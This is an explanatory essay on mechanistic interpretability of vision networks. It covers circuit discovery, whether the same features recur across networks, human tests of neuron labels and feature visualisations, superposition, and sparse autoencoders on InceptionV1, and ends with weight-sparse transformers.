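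This method can't detect much of what inhibition does, including the black-and-white detector's main circuit. When a colour neuron inhibits a later neuron, silencing the colour neuron increases the later one's activation. This gives the connection a negative score, and Kwon and colleagues set all negative scores to zero. The second condition would also exclude the connection, because the photographs that most excite a colour neuron won't be the ones that most excite a detector for the absence of colour.

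Other work studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding grids of weights over the image. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for the connections that matter to a category by comparing pairs of images, one with the object and one altered to remove evidence of it. The researchers swap activations between the two images, a technique called activation patching, and keep the connections that affect the network's decision. They also use these circuits to steer the model's behaviour.

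*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) builds circuits from learned features instead of neurons. It compares sparse autoencoders, whose features reconstruct the activity of a single layer, with cross-layer transcoders, whose features predict what later layers compute. On 50 randomly chosen ImageNet categories in three kinds of vision transformer, the transcoder circuits were consistently more faithful and complete.

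Automatic methods also depend on the images a researcher gives them. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that adding, removing or replacing a few images can change the resulting circuit unpredictably. A circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may fail on crocodiles in water. In one of their examples, a circuit for the African crocodile included a neuron for birds.

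Their remedy is to run the search on many subsets of the image set, each made by deleting a random part of it, and keep only the neurons that nearly every run selects. They prove that small changes to the image set can't overturn these selections.

Suppose each run deletes each image with a probability of 0.9, and a neuron appears in more than 95% of the runs. If five of the images are replaced, the chance that a run deletes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the replacements don't affect such a run. At worst, the neuron disappears from the other 41% of runs, which still leaves it in a majority of at least 54%. With six replacements, the guaranteed share falls to about 48%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

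On images unlike those used in the search, certified vision circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, with up to 41% fewer neurons. This supports the idea that unstable neurons are often irrelevant. But a stable neuron can be irrelevant too. For example, if every crocodile photograph in the set also shows a riverbank, a riverbank neuron will appear in nearly every run.

These methods test which parts of a network matter, whereas the *Distill* diagrams relied largely on human judgement for this. They don't explain what the parts compute. Even with the 13-kernel circuit, someone had to look at it and recognise a magenta dot.

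### Whether the same circuits form elsewhere

A careful study of InceptionV1 can also help explain other networks if they build the same detectors. Olah and colleagues call this recurrence across networks universality. In 2020 they reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. They also saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365 and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

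They still called this evidence anecdotal, because they had spent little time comparing networks systematically. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons may detect different features. For example, a fur detector would correlate with a dog detector.

A proper test would first establish what the neurons detect in each network, using something like the seven arguments. It would then find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. A curve detector in VGG19 could pass the first part and fail the second if it were built from a different pattern of weights.

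The *Distill* group later did part of this for high-low frequency detectors. It compared the detectors' factors across networks, and so compared their weights, not just their responses. But this work covers only one family of early features, not the dog-head circuit or the black-and-white detector.

Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the universality claim. Olah mentions in a talk that some models trained to play Atari games largely don't seem to learn meaningful features of the kind found in ImageNet models. Most of the networks in the comparison were trained on a wide variety of natural images, so universality may depend on that kind of training.

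Animal vision is a more independent comparison, because animals do not learn to see from ImageNet. Neuroscientists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding them in networks was encouraging but not very surprising. An odd detail that networks and brains may share is more informative. Curve detectors in many networks also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. When a team searched for the image that most excited a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the best images it found was a round shape with lines sticking outwards. The *Distill* group calls this weak evidence, and both systems could have learned the pattern from wheels, clocks and similar objects.

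Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in artificial networks and only later in animals would be extremely strong evidence. The mouse neurons that resemble high-low frequency detectors come close to this, though the match isn't exact. The match is also only between features, and recordings of neurons' responses can't show whether the mouse brain connects its neurons in the same way.

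Research on circuits could continue even if universality is false. Olah and colleagues say that researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and hope these don't change every year. If universality is true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and look for the same entries in each new network.

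## Whether neurons are named correctly

Reading a single weight and comparing circuits across networks both depend on naming the neurons correctly. Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision.

Together, these figures imply that a much smaller share of neurons is understood in the later layers. In early vision, 80% of the 1,056 neurons is about 845. The other 2,155 or so understood neurons are among nearly 9,000 in the later layers, or about 24% of them. Reading a weight requires understanding both of the neurons it connects. If the group had picked its neurons at random within each part of the network, people could read 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the connections within early vision, but only about 6% of those between later layers. The real shares may be higher, since someone who understands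 one neuron will often study its neighbours next.

All of this depends on the group's own judgement, and Olah's slides don't define "quite well".

### Sorting early vision by hand

The *Distill* group sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families. The project began with Olah trying to spend at least a little time on every neuron. The group called the families ad hoc. It suspected that some were real, but said that many others were grouped for convenience or were ones it had little confidence in. It argued that a classification can be useful before there is a theory to explain it, as the classification of species was before genetics.

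That is reasonable, but some neurons got only a few minutes of attention, so a neuron could probably count toward the 80% without anything like the seven arguments for the curve detectors.

The published lists of each neuron's 50 strongest connections help readers notice when examples were chosen selectively. But the lists represent each neighbouring neuron with its feature visualisation, so readers can't tell from them whether that visualisation is misleading.

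### Labels from a program

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons automatically. It uses photographs in which people have marked the pixels that show each of a fixed list of concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the score for a label as

score = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

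The *Distill* group compared such labels with its own. Many neurons in mixed3b looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but the program matched them weakly to something else, often an object that seems too complex for such an early layer. Neuron 372, for example, matched "cat" best, although it appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a whisker neuron is active at 100 positions, 90 of them on cats and 10 on dogs:

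| Label | Positions with the label | Of these, neuron active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2,000 | 90 | 90 / 2,010 = 0.04 |
| Dog | 2,000 | 10 | 10 / 2,090 = 0.005 |
| Whiskers | 120 | 80 | 80 / 140 = 0.57 |

If the list of concepts has no entry for whiskers, "cat" gets the highest score, 0.04. A person reading the weights from this neuron would then think the network already recognises cats in mixed3b.

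"Whiskers" is also only a judgement based on pictures, though a more plausible one. The group chose this neuron because it was a fun example, so we can't use it to estimate how often automatic labels are wrong.

Later programs have far larger vocabularies. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) chooses its labels from 20,000 common English words, and people who compared them with each neuron's most activating images agreed with the labels on average. But this test is too easy, because a whisker neuron's ten most activating photographs probably all show cats, so raters would also accept the label "cat".

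In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a label describes a neuron's activity across all inputs. By that standard, the label "cat" would lose points for every photograph of a cat seen from behind if the neuron didn't respond to that view.

Another approach avoids photographs. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a blank white image to a vision network, artificially activates one feature, and has an attached language model describe the image. Since the image contains no cat, a whisker feature can't be named after the animal around the whiskers. The description still depends on how the language model interprets an artificial signal.

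### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

If a feature visualisation shows what a neuron detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs activate the neuron. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a neuron, either feature visualisations or ImageNet photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

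Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

We can convert these scores into a rough measure of knowledge. If participants know the answer in a fraction k of trials and guess in the rest, they score k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so k is twice the score minus 1.

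| Reference images | Correct | Known, if the rest is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Set of visualisations | 82% | 64% |
| Set of photographs | 92% | 84% |
| One visualisation | 65% | 30% |
| One photograph | 73% | 46% |

The lower half of the table is a warning about diagrams that show a single picture for each neuron, as many circuit diagrams do.

Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen neurons with ones picked for their clear visualisations. The difference was small and not statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring about the use of selected examples. But with only ten participants, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

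Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task. If a neuron detects feathers, its reference photographs and the correct answer will mostly show birds. A participant can then match the birds without noticing the feathers.

### Predicting the effect of a change

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict what causes a neuron to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron in InceptionV1, each with a square patch covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. If the photograph shows a bird, matching birds doesn't help, because both copies show the same one.

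Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts. Chance accuracy was again 50%.

Without any references, the crowd workers got 60% right. They may have guessed that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. They got 67 to 68% right with feature visualisations, and 66 to 67% with photographs or the other kinds of reference. The experts scored in the same range.

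People didn't gain more causal knowledge from visualisations than from photographs. This is a problem for the argument that visualisations provide causal evidence and photographs only correlations, although the argument is correct about how the visualisations are made.

The experiment sampled neurons only from the 3-by-3 and pooling branches of the Inception modules, so it couldn't include the black-and-white detector, which is in a 5-by-5 branch.

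### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the two-photograph task to nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

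No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even among those that were larger or trained on more data. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and with visualisations they always did worse. The researchers had reason to expect improvement, because a larger network has more neurons, so fewer features should have to share a neuron, and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

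InceptionV1 may be a favourable case, at least for visualisations, because researchers had mostly tuned the method on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting the method's main settings separately for each neuron.

Their most worrying result came from making the two photographs in the task slightly less extreme. Originally, the choice was between photographs that activated the neuron most and least across all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers instead used photographs from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activation and correspondingly less extreme ones at the low end. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were visualisations.

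A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. The next layer also receives these moderate activations, and the weights multiply them just as they multiply the extreme ones. A name that fits only the photographs with the most extreme activations therefore explains only a small part of what a weight passes on.

### Shortcuts in the test

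Even the scores on the easy version may be too high. Participants usually also see the images that activate the neuron least, so they can sometimes rule out the wrong answer without understanding the neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this by replacing the reference images that activate each neuron most with photographs from the middle of its ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

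ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to interpret. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer's is 26 or 27 points above its own, so the order reverses. Small differences between networks in the 2023 experiment therefore mean little, although the finding that scores drop steeply on less extreme photographs still holds.

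For some neurons, though, learning what doesn't activate them means understanding them. A participant who notices that a black-and-white detector's least activating images are all colourful has learned most of what there is to know about it.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating wrong answers. In one, people click on the part of a new image where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers used features from sparse autoencoders, rather than single neurons, in six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

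On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained to classify labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of similar size, trained either on images without labels or on images paired with text, scored between 71 and 80. A model's performance on visual tasks didn't predict its score, though with only six models a moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a visualisation method that four human and two AI raters found clearer than two earlier methods in a blind comparison. But people can still be confident and wrong about a feature when the pictures of it are clear.

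Colin and colleagues found that models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual neurons. Both results could be correct, since the first study compared model averages and the second compared neurons, many of which may respond to several unrelated things.

### Scoring names without people

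By the 2023 estimate, testing every neuron in GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents an automatic score that agrees well with the human results. The score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of models, but this is weaker evidence for the score now that part of that ranking appears to come from shortcuts.

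Other automatic measures give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that common models differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret, and that transformers and smaller, weaker convolutional networks are usually harder.

The choice of measure may explain much of this. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several measures of sparse-autoencoder features in vision models. One measure tests how well a description of a feature predicts its activations. A language model writes the description from captions of image patches and the feature's activations. A language model then uses the description to predict the activations on other images. The researchers checked this score in a user study. The established measures agreed neither with this score nor with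 one another, so a feature that looks interpretable by one measure may not by another.

### Pictures as variable names

The *Distill* group can answer much of this criticism, because it never claimed that a visualisation captures everything a neuron does. It treats the picture only as a name for the neuron, like a variable name in code, and holds that other evidence has to show the name is right.

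Olah's example is neuron 409 in mixed4b, whose most activating photographs show dog heads. The photographs alone don't rule out a snout detector that covers a large area, or a detector for fur that grows only on heads. The visualisation contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which favours "dog head". The photographs can also reveal a second kind of image that activates the neuron. Olah and colleagues think the visualisation and photographs together are already quite a strong argument that the neuron detects dog heads.

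The reply is fair but incomplete. Participants in the experiments saw only reference images and usually answered within seconds, whereas the group could also study the weights and spend hours on a neuron. But in the 2021 experiment, participants who saw both visualisations and photographs did no better than the others. Names for the many neurons that nobody studied for hours also rely mostly on the pictures. Feature visualisations can be made misleading, so a convincing picture isn't enough to establish a name.

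The weights provide a further check, because the names in a circuit have to make sense together. The car detector's weights place windows above wheels, which would be a strange coincidence if the window and wheel detectors had the wrong names. The black-and-white detector's formula includes no spatial arrangement, so its circuit would look just as sensible if someone had mistaken an orange detector for a red one. That mistake would do little harm, since either colour inhibits the neuron, but mistaking a texture detector for a colour detector would change what the circuit means.

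## Mixed neurons, small weights and attempts to separate them

Some neurons respond to unrelated things, so no single name describes them correctly. Neuron 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so each of its weights affects how the network handles all three. Neurons like this are the main obstacle to understanding a whole network. Another obstacle is the many small weights that circuit diagrams leave out, and the two problems may be closely related.

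### One weight, many connections

Feature visualisations of neuron 55 show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a subtle property that all three share. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the neuron detects something common to cat faces and car fronts, such as two round, shiny spots side by side.

A neuron can respond to different things without being polysemantic. The dog-head detector fires for heads facing left or right, but both are dog heads, and a later dog detector can use either. It's hard to think of a later neuron that could use "cat leg or car front" in the same way.

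Suppose neuron 55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, has a weight of +0.3 to a later neuron that responds to trucks and sofas. That one weight covers six pairings. Three make sense, because car fronts are evidence for trucks, and cat faces and cat legs are weak evidence for sofas. The other three, such as cat legs exciting a truck detector, exist only because the network has a single number for all six. When each neuron has five meanings, Olah and colleagues count 25 connections in one weight. A neuron with ten such inputs would have 250 connections represented by ten weights.

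The network can still get the right answer, because weights from other neurons can cancel the harmful pairings. But a researcher can't understand the +0.3 without also studying those other neurons.

### A clean car detector that the next layer mixes up

The car detector in mixed4c is a clean detector for windows above wheels, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is evidence against the idea that mixed neurons form because the network never learned to tell their triggers apart.

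The network therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, which is why Olah and colleagues call polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". Training involves no intent, so they must mean that sharing neurons lowers the network's error. They believe sharing does this by freeing neurons for more important tasks.

An invented layer of four neurons shows how this could work. Each neuron outputs 1 for one breed of dog, and a car raises all four by 0.5. A later layer reads the two kinds of feature with

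car = ReLU(N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ − 1)

breed 1 = ReLU(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − N₄)

| At one position | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | N₄ | Car | Breed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Breed 1 and a car | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Breeds 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four neurons hold five features, and the later layer recovers each feature correctly when it appears alone. In the last two rows, the layer misses a dog beside a car and mistakes two dogs for a car. If cars appear at 1% of positions and dogs at 5%, independently of each other, they coincide at only 0.05% of positions, or one in 2,000. The network therefore needs one fewer neuron but makes errors on very few images.

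The savings grow with the size of the layer. A layer with n neurons can hold only n perpendicular directions, but Olah and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 500 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√500, or 0.045. A feature that is active at 1 adds about 0.045, up or down, to the reading of an unrelated feature. Twenty active features together add roughly 0.045 × √20 = 0.2, which a small negative bias can remove. If 500 are active at once, the interference reaches about 1, which is enough to hide the signal. ReLU leaves less room for features than this estimate suggests, because activations can't be negative.

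The car circuit is good evidence that the network mixes features it has already separated. It's weaker evidence of why the network does this, because Olah and colleagues didn't measure what it saves by sharing neurons. A shortage of neurons may not be the whole cause, since the larger networks in the 2023 comparison were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. But larger networks may learn more features and use the extra neurons for those.

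### The long tail of small weights

A neuron in the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a. A diagram with six grids of 25 weights shows 150 of them and omits the other 6,250. *Visualizing Weights* says "We don't know" how much the omitted weights matter.

The combined effect of the missing weights depends on their signs as well as their size. Suppose each of the 6,250 missing weights changes the neuron's input by 0.001 on some image. If their signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.001 × √6,250 = 0.08. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 6.25, far more than a single strong weight is likely to contribute. To find out which is true, a researcher has to know what the small weights have in common, which a diagram of the largest ones doesn't show.

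Superposition is one reason why they might work together. Suppose an earlier feature excites a later one with a strength of 0.5. If each feature has its own neuron, the connection is a single weight of 0.5. Now spread the earlier feature evenly over k neurons and the later one over m neurons, as directions of length 1. The same connection then consists of k × m weights, each of size

0.5 / √(k × m)

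With 100 neurons on each side, there are 10,000 weights of 0.005. None of them would appear in a list of a neuron's 50 strongest connections, but together they are as strong as the single weight of 0.5. *Visualizing Weights* makes the same point less formally, saying that polysemantic neurons suggest there could be a "very important and subtle story" in the small weights.

Some small weights may be by-products of shared neurons and do nothing useful. The hand-built curve detectors are less robust than the learned ones, which suggests that some small weights do matter but doesn't show how many.

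### Replacing neurons with features

If features are directions, one remedy is to find the directions and read the weights between them instead. Sparse autoencoders do this by rewriting a layer's activity x, a list with one number per neuron, as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the activation of the corresponding feature, and b is a constant. There are usually several times more features than neurons, but only a few should be active at once. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual recipe. An encoder computes each f as a weighted sum of the neurons followed by a ReLU, and training minimises

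(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. In the four-neuron example, a car produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The autoencoder could describe this exactly as half of each breed, with a total activity of 2. It could also learn the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as a feature and describe the car with a total activity of 1. Both descriptions have no error, so the penalty favours the car feature, which the autoencoder can learn without labels.

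The same penalty can also produce unwanted features by merging two things that the network represents separately. If breeds 1 and 2 often appeared together, the layer would often contain (1, 1, 0, 0). The penalty for this vector would be 2 with two separate features, but only 1.41 with a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0).

The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. For a feature whose true activation is 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, and the best value is f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the autoencoder's activation is 0.95 instead of 1.

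Once both layers have features, the weight between two of them follows from the formula for circuits of directions, with d for the earlier feature's direction, W for the network's weights and e for the later feature's encoder weights:

feature weight = sum of dᵢWᵢⱼeⱼ over all pairs of neurons

Suppose a later truck neuron receives +0.6 from each of the four neurons and has a bias of −0.6. If we look at the neurons one at a time, four breeds of dog seem to excite a truck detector. The weight from the car feature is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, so a car produces 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, while a dog produces 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The strongest feature weight now correctly comes from cars. But each breed still has a feature weight of 0.6, even though a dog alone doesn't activate the truck neuron, so changing from neurons to features doesn't remove every misleading connection.

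There can be many of these in practice, so some researchers turned to attribution graphs for language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* notes that another approach needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. The feature weight also ignores any ReLU between the two layers, which carries the same risks as it does for expanded weights.

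### Features in InceptionV1

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Gorton later applied the method to the network where the circuits project began.

Gorton gave the autoencoders two features per neuron in conv2d0, four in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight in mixed3a and mixed3b. She trained each autoencoder on 5 billion samples of activity, taken from ten positions per ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so she sampled strongly active positions more often to save computing time. Weak activations therefore had less influence on the features, although later layers receive them too.

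The features also helped explain some neurons that people had struggled to name. Olah's group had not been able to categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur at the same angle.

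Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples rather than a count of how many features make sense. She also had to correct a widely used PyTorch version of InceptionV1, because small errors in its normalisation step significantly changed the network's behaviour.

To save more computing time, Gorton trained on only one branch of each Inception module, the 3-by-3 branch in mixed3a and the 5-by-5 branch in mixed3b. The nine black-and-white detectors are in mixed3a's 5-by-5 branch, so her autoencoder didn't cover them. She had expected features to stay within one branch, but in a later autoencoder for all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. Her features remain valid, but autoencoders for single branches miss any feature that needs neurons from several branches.

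*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* therefore uses whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. It also replaces the penalty on activity with a fixed limit, keeping the 32 most active features at each position and setting the others to zero, which avoids the shrinkage described above. Each autoencoder has 16 features per neuron and was trained on about a billion samples. Using this limit and the same weights for the encoder and decoder also reduces the number of "dead" features that never activate. The paper cites a language-model autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

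In the 5-by-5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, the study found features for animals in particular poses or parts of the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e, features for particular species. It also traced a circuit in which two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and animals facing right, lead to a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which leads to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs. The start of this circuit resembles the dog-head circuit, which also combines two directions into one detector. To find such links, a researcher can delete the activity most closely related to a feature, see which activity changes most in the next layer, and look for the feature that best matches it. The deletion tests an effect in the running network, but the final match to a feature is approximate.

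The claim that these features belong to a branch is less secure. For the mixed4c feature, neurons in the 5-by-5 branch make up around 40% of the direction's "norm", but the paper doesn't specify which norm. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, that branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. A direction spread evenly over the layer would give the branch 12.5% if the norm is a sum of absolute values, or √(64/512), about 35%, if it is the square root of a sum of squares. The reported 40% is well above the first figure but barely above the second.

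Researchers still apply sparse autoencoders to newer convolutional networks. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the last feature stage of a ConvNeXt network that classifies aircraft. Naming the features remains a problem. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that the usual method, looking at the images that activate a feature most, works only when the feature responds to something in one place, and some features in vision transformers don't.

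### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

A circuit of autoencoder features describes an approximation of the network, so part of what it shows may come from the approximation. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid this error in *DUNE* by splitting the neuron itself. They collect the image positions that activate a neuron most and calculate each earlier neuron's contribution at each position (its activation times its weight). They then group positions with similar contributions, and each group becomes a subunit. If an earlier neuron matters mainly to one group, its whole weight goes to that subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight.

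For example, take a neuron with weights of 0.6 from whiskers, 0.5 from headlights and 0.2 from edges, and a bias of −0.3:

| | Whiskers | Headlights | Edges | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Cat subunit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Car subunit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

If whiskers and edges are both active at 1, the cat subunit gives 0.55 and the car subunit gives −0.05. These add up to 0.5, which is what the original neuron receives. The two subunits' weights add up to the original weight for every input, so the same is true of every image, and the rest of the network works as before.

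Bağcı and colleagues report that their subunits respond to single concepts with a consistency at least competitive with that of other methods' subunits. They also list ordinary sparse autoencoders as unstable, meaning that repeated training gives different features. The exact sum doesn't show that a split is right, because any division of the weights into parts that add up to the originals, even a random one, would preserve the network equally well.

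The method also splits neurons one at a time. If a network spreads its car feature over ten dog neurons, splitting them could produce ten car subunits, and someone would still have to recognise these as parts of one feature. Autoencoders handle this case better because a single direction can cover all ten neurons.

### Small models of single brain cells

Another remedy is to look for a smaller network that does the same job. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) did this for neurons in V4, a middle area of the macaque visual system, in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*. They first built a 60-million-parameter network that predicts how V4 neurons respond to images, alternating between recording from the animals and training the network. They then compressed it into models of comparable accuracy with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer.

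According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work*, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton trained a small "student" network to copy a large one, then repeatedly removed redundant filters. Each compact model predicts the responses of a single neuron. The models' early layers are nearly the same, with filters for edges, curves and colour contrasts, but the models differ in a later "consolidation" step.

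One of them detects small dots, and the team could trace how. Four filters for corner-like curves excite the model neuron, and two filters for long, continuous edges inhibit it. In an example with invented numbers, a small dot might activate each curve filter at 1 and each edge filter at 0.1, giving 4 − 0.2 = 3.8. A large dot might activate each curve filter at 0.5 and each edge filter at 1, giving 2 − 2 = 0. Without the inhibition, the model neuron would respond to the large dot at 2. As in the lemon detector, the negative weights narrow what the neuron responds to.

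This is a hypothesis about the monkey's own wiring that experiments can now test. The models do predict the cells' responses well. ScienceBlog reports that images designed to excite particular neurons produced stronger responses than 98% of randomly chosen pictures did.

Compression works here partly because the task is narrow. Separate 12,000-parameter models for each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons would need about 120 million parameters in total, while the whole network has 6.8 million. Sharing early filters between the models would reduce the total, and Cowley and colleagues found that their models do have similar early filters. According to ScienceBlog, it is not yet known whether the approach scales to the full diversity of cortical cells.

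The result shows that a simple circuit can produce the response, but it doesn't show that the large network contained that circuit or that its small weights were useless. The student learned its own weights, so it may do with a few strong connections what the large network did with thousands of weak ones.

### Language models with few connections

Researchers can also limit the number of connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by a team at OpenAI, does this for language models that predict Python code, not for vision networks. After each training step, the team sets all but the largest entries in each grid of weights to zero. The limit tightens during training until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

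This should discourage superposition. In the earlier example, connecting two features that each occupy 100 neurons takes 10,000 weights, while connecting two pure neurons takes one. A network with a tight limit on its weights can't make many connections between features spread over that many neurons.

The team compared sparse and dense models of similar capability on 20 simple tasks, and the sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

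Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. The team inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, which is encouraging because the prediction came from a circuit in a sparse model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. It is still difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Researchers studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. On harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

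*Visualizing Weights* expressed hope in 2021 that sparse networks might get rid of the long tail, but called it speculative whether lessons from sparse networks would apply to ordinary ones. The OpenAI team tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert its activity into that of an existing dense model and back. When the researchers changed "double quotation mark" to "single" inside the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

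### How many single weights make sense

Circuits chosen for their simplicity don't show how readable the rest of a sparse model is. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. For one weight in a model trained on children's stories, the predictions changed mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

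To check a rule, the researchers restored the deleted weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose deleting the weight raises the model's error by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 0.0008 of that, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the places it excluded accounted for no more than 25%, and it applied to at most half of the text.

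| Language model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, since the share of weights that pass reliably is more than six times as high in the sparse story model as in the dense one, which has the same architecture. The higher figures on the original text show that testing an explanation on the examples that suggested it can make it look better than it is. On a single new piece of text, 9.0% of the weights in the dense story model and 5.0% of those in Pythia-70m still passed. Most of these failed the stricter test in the last column, which averages the score over ten new pieces.

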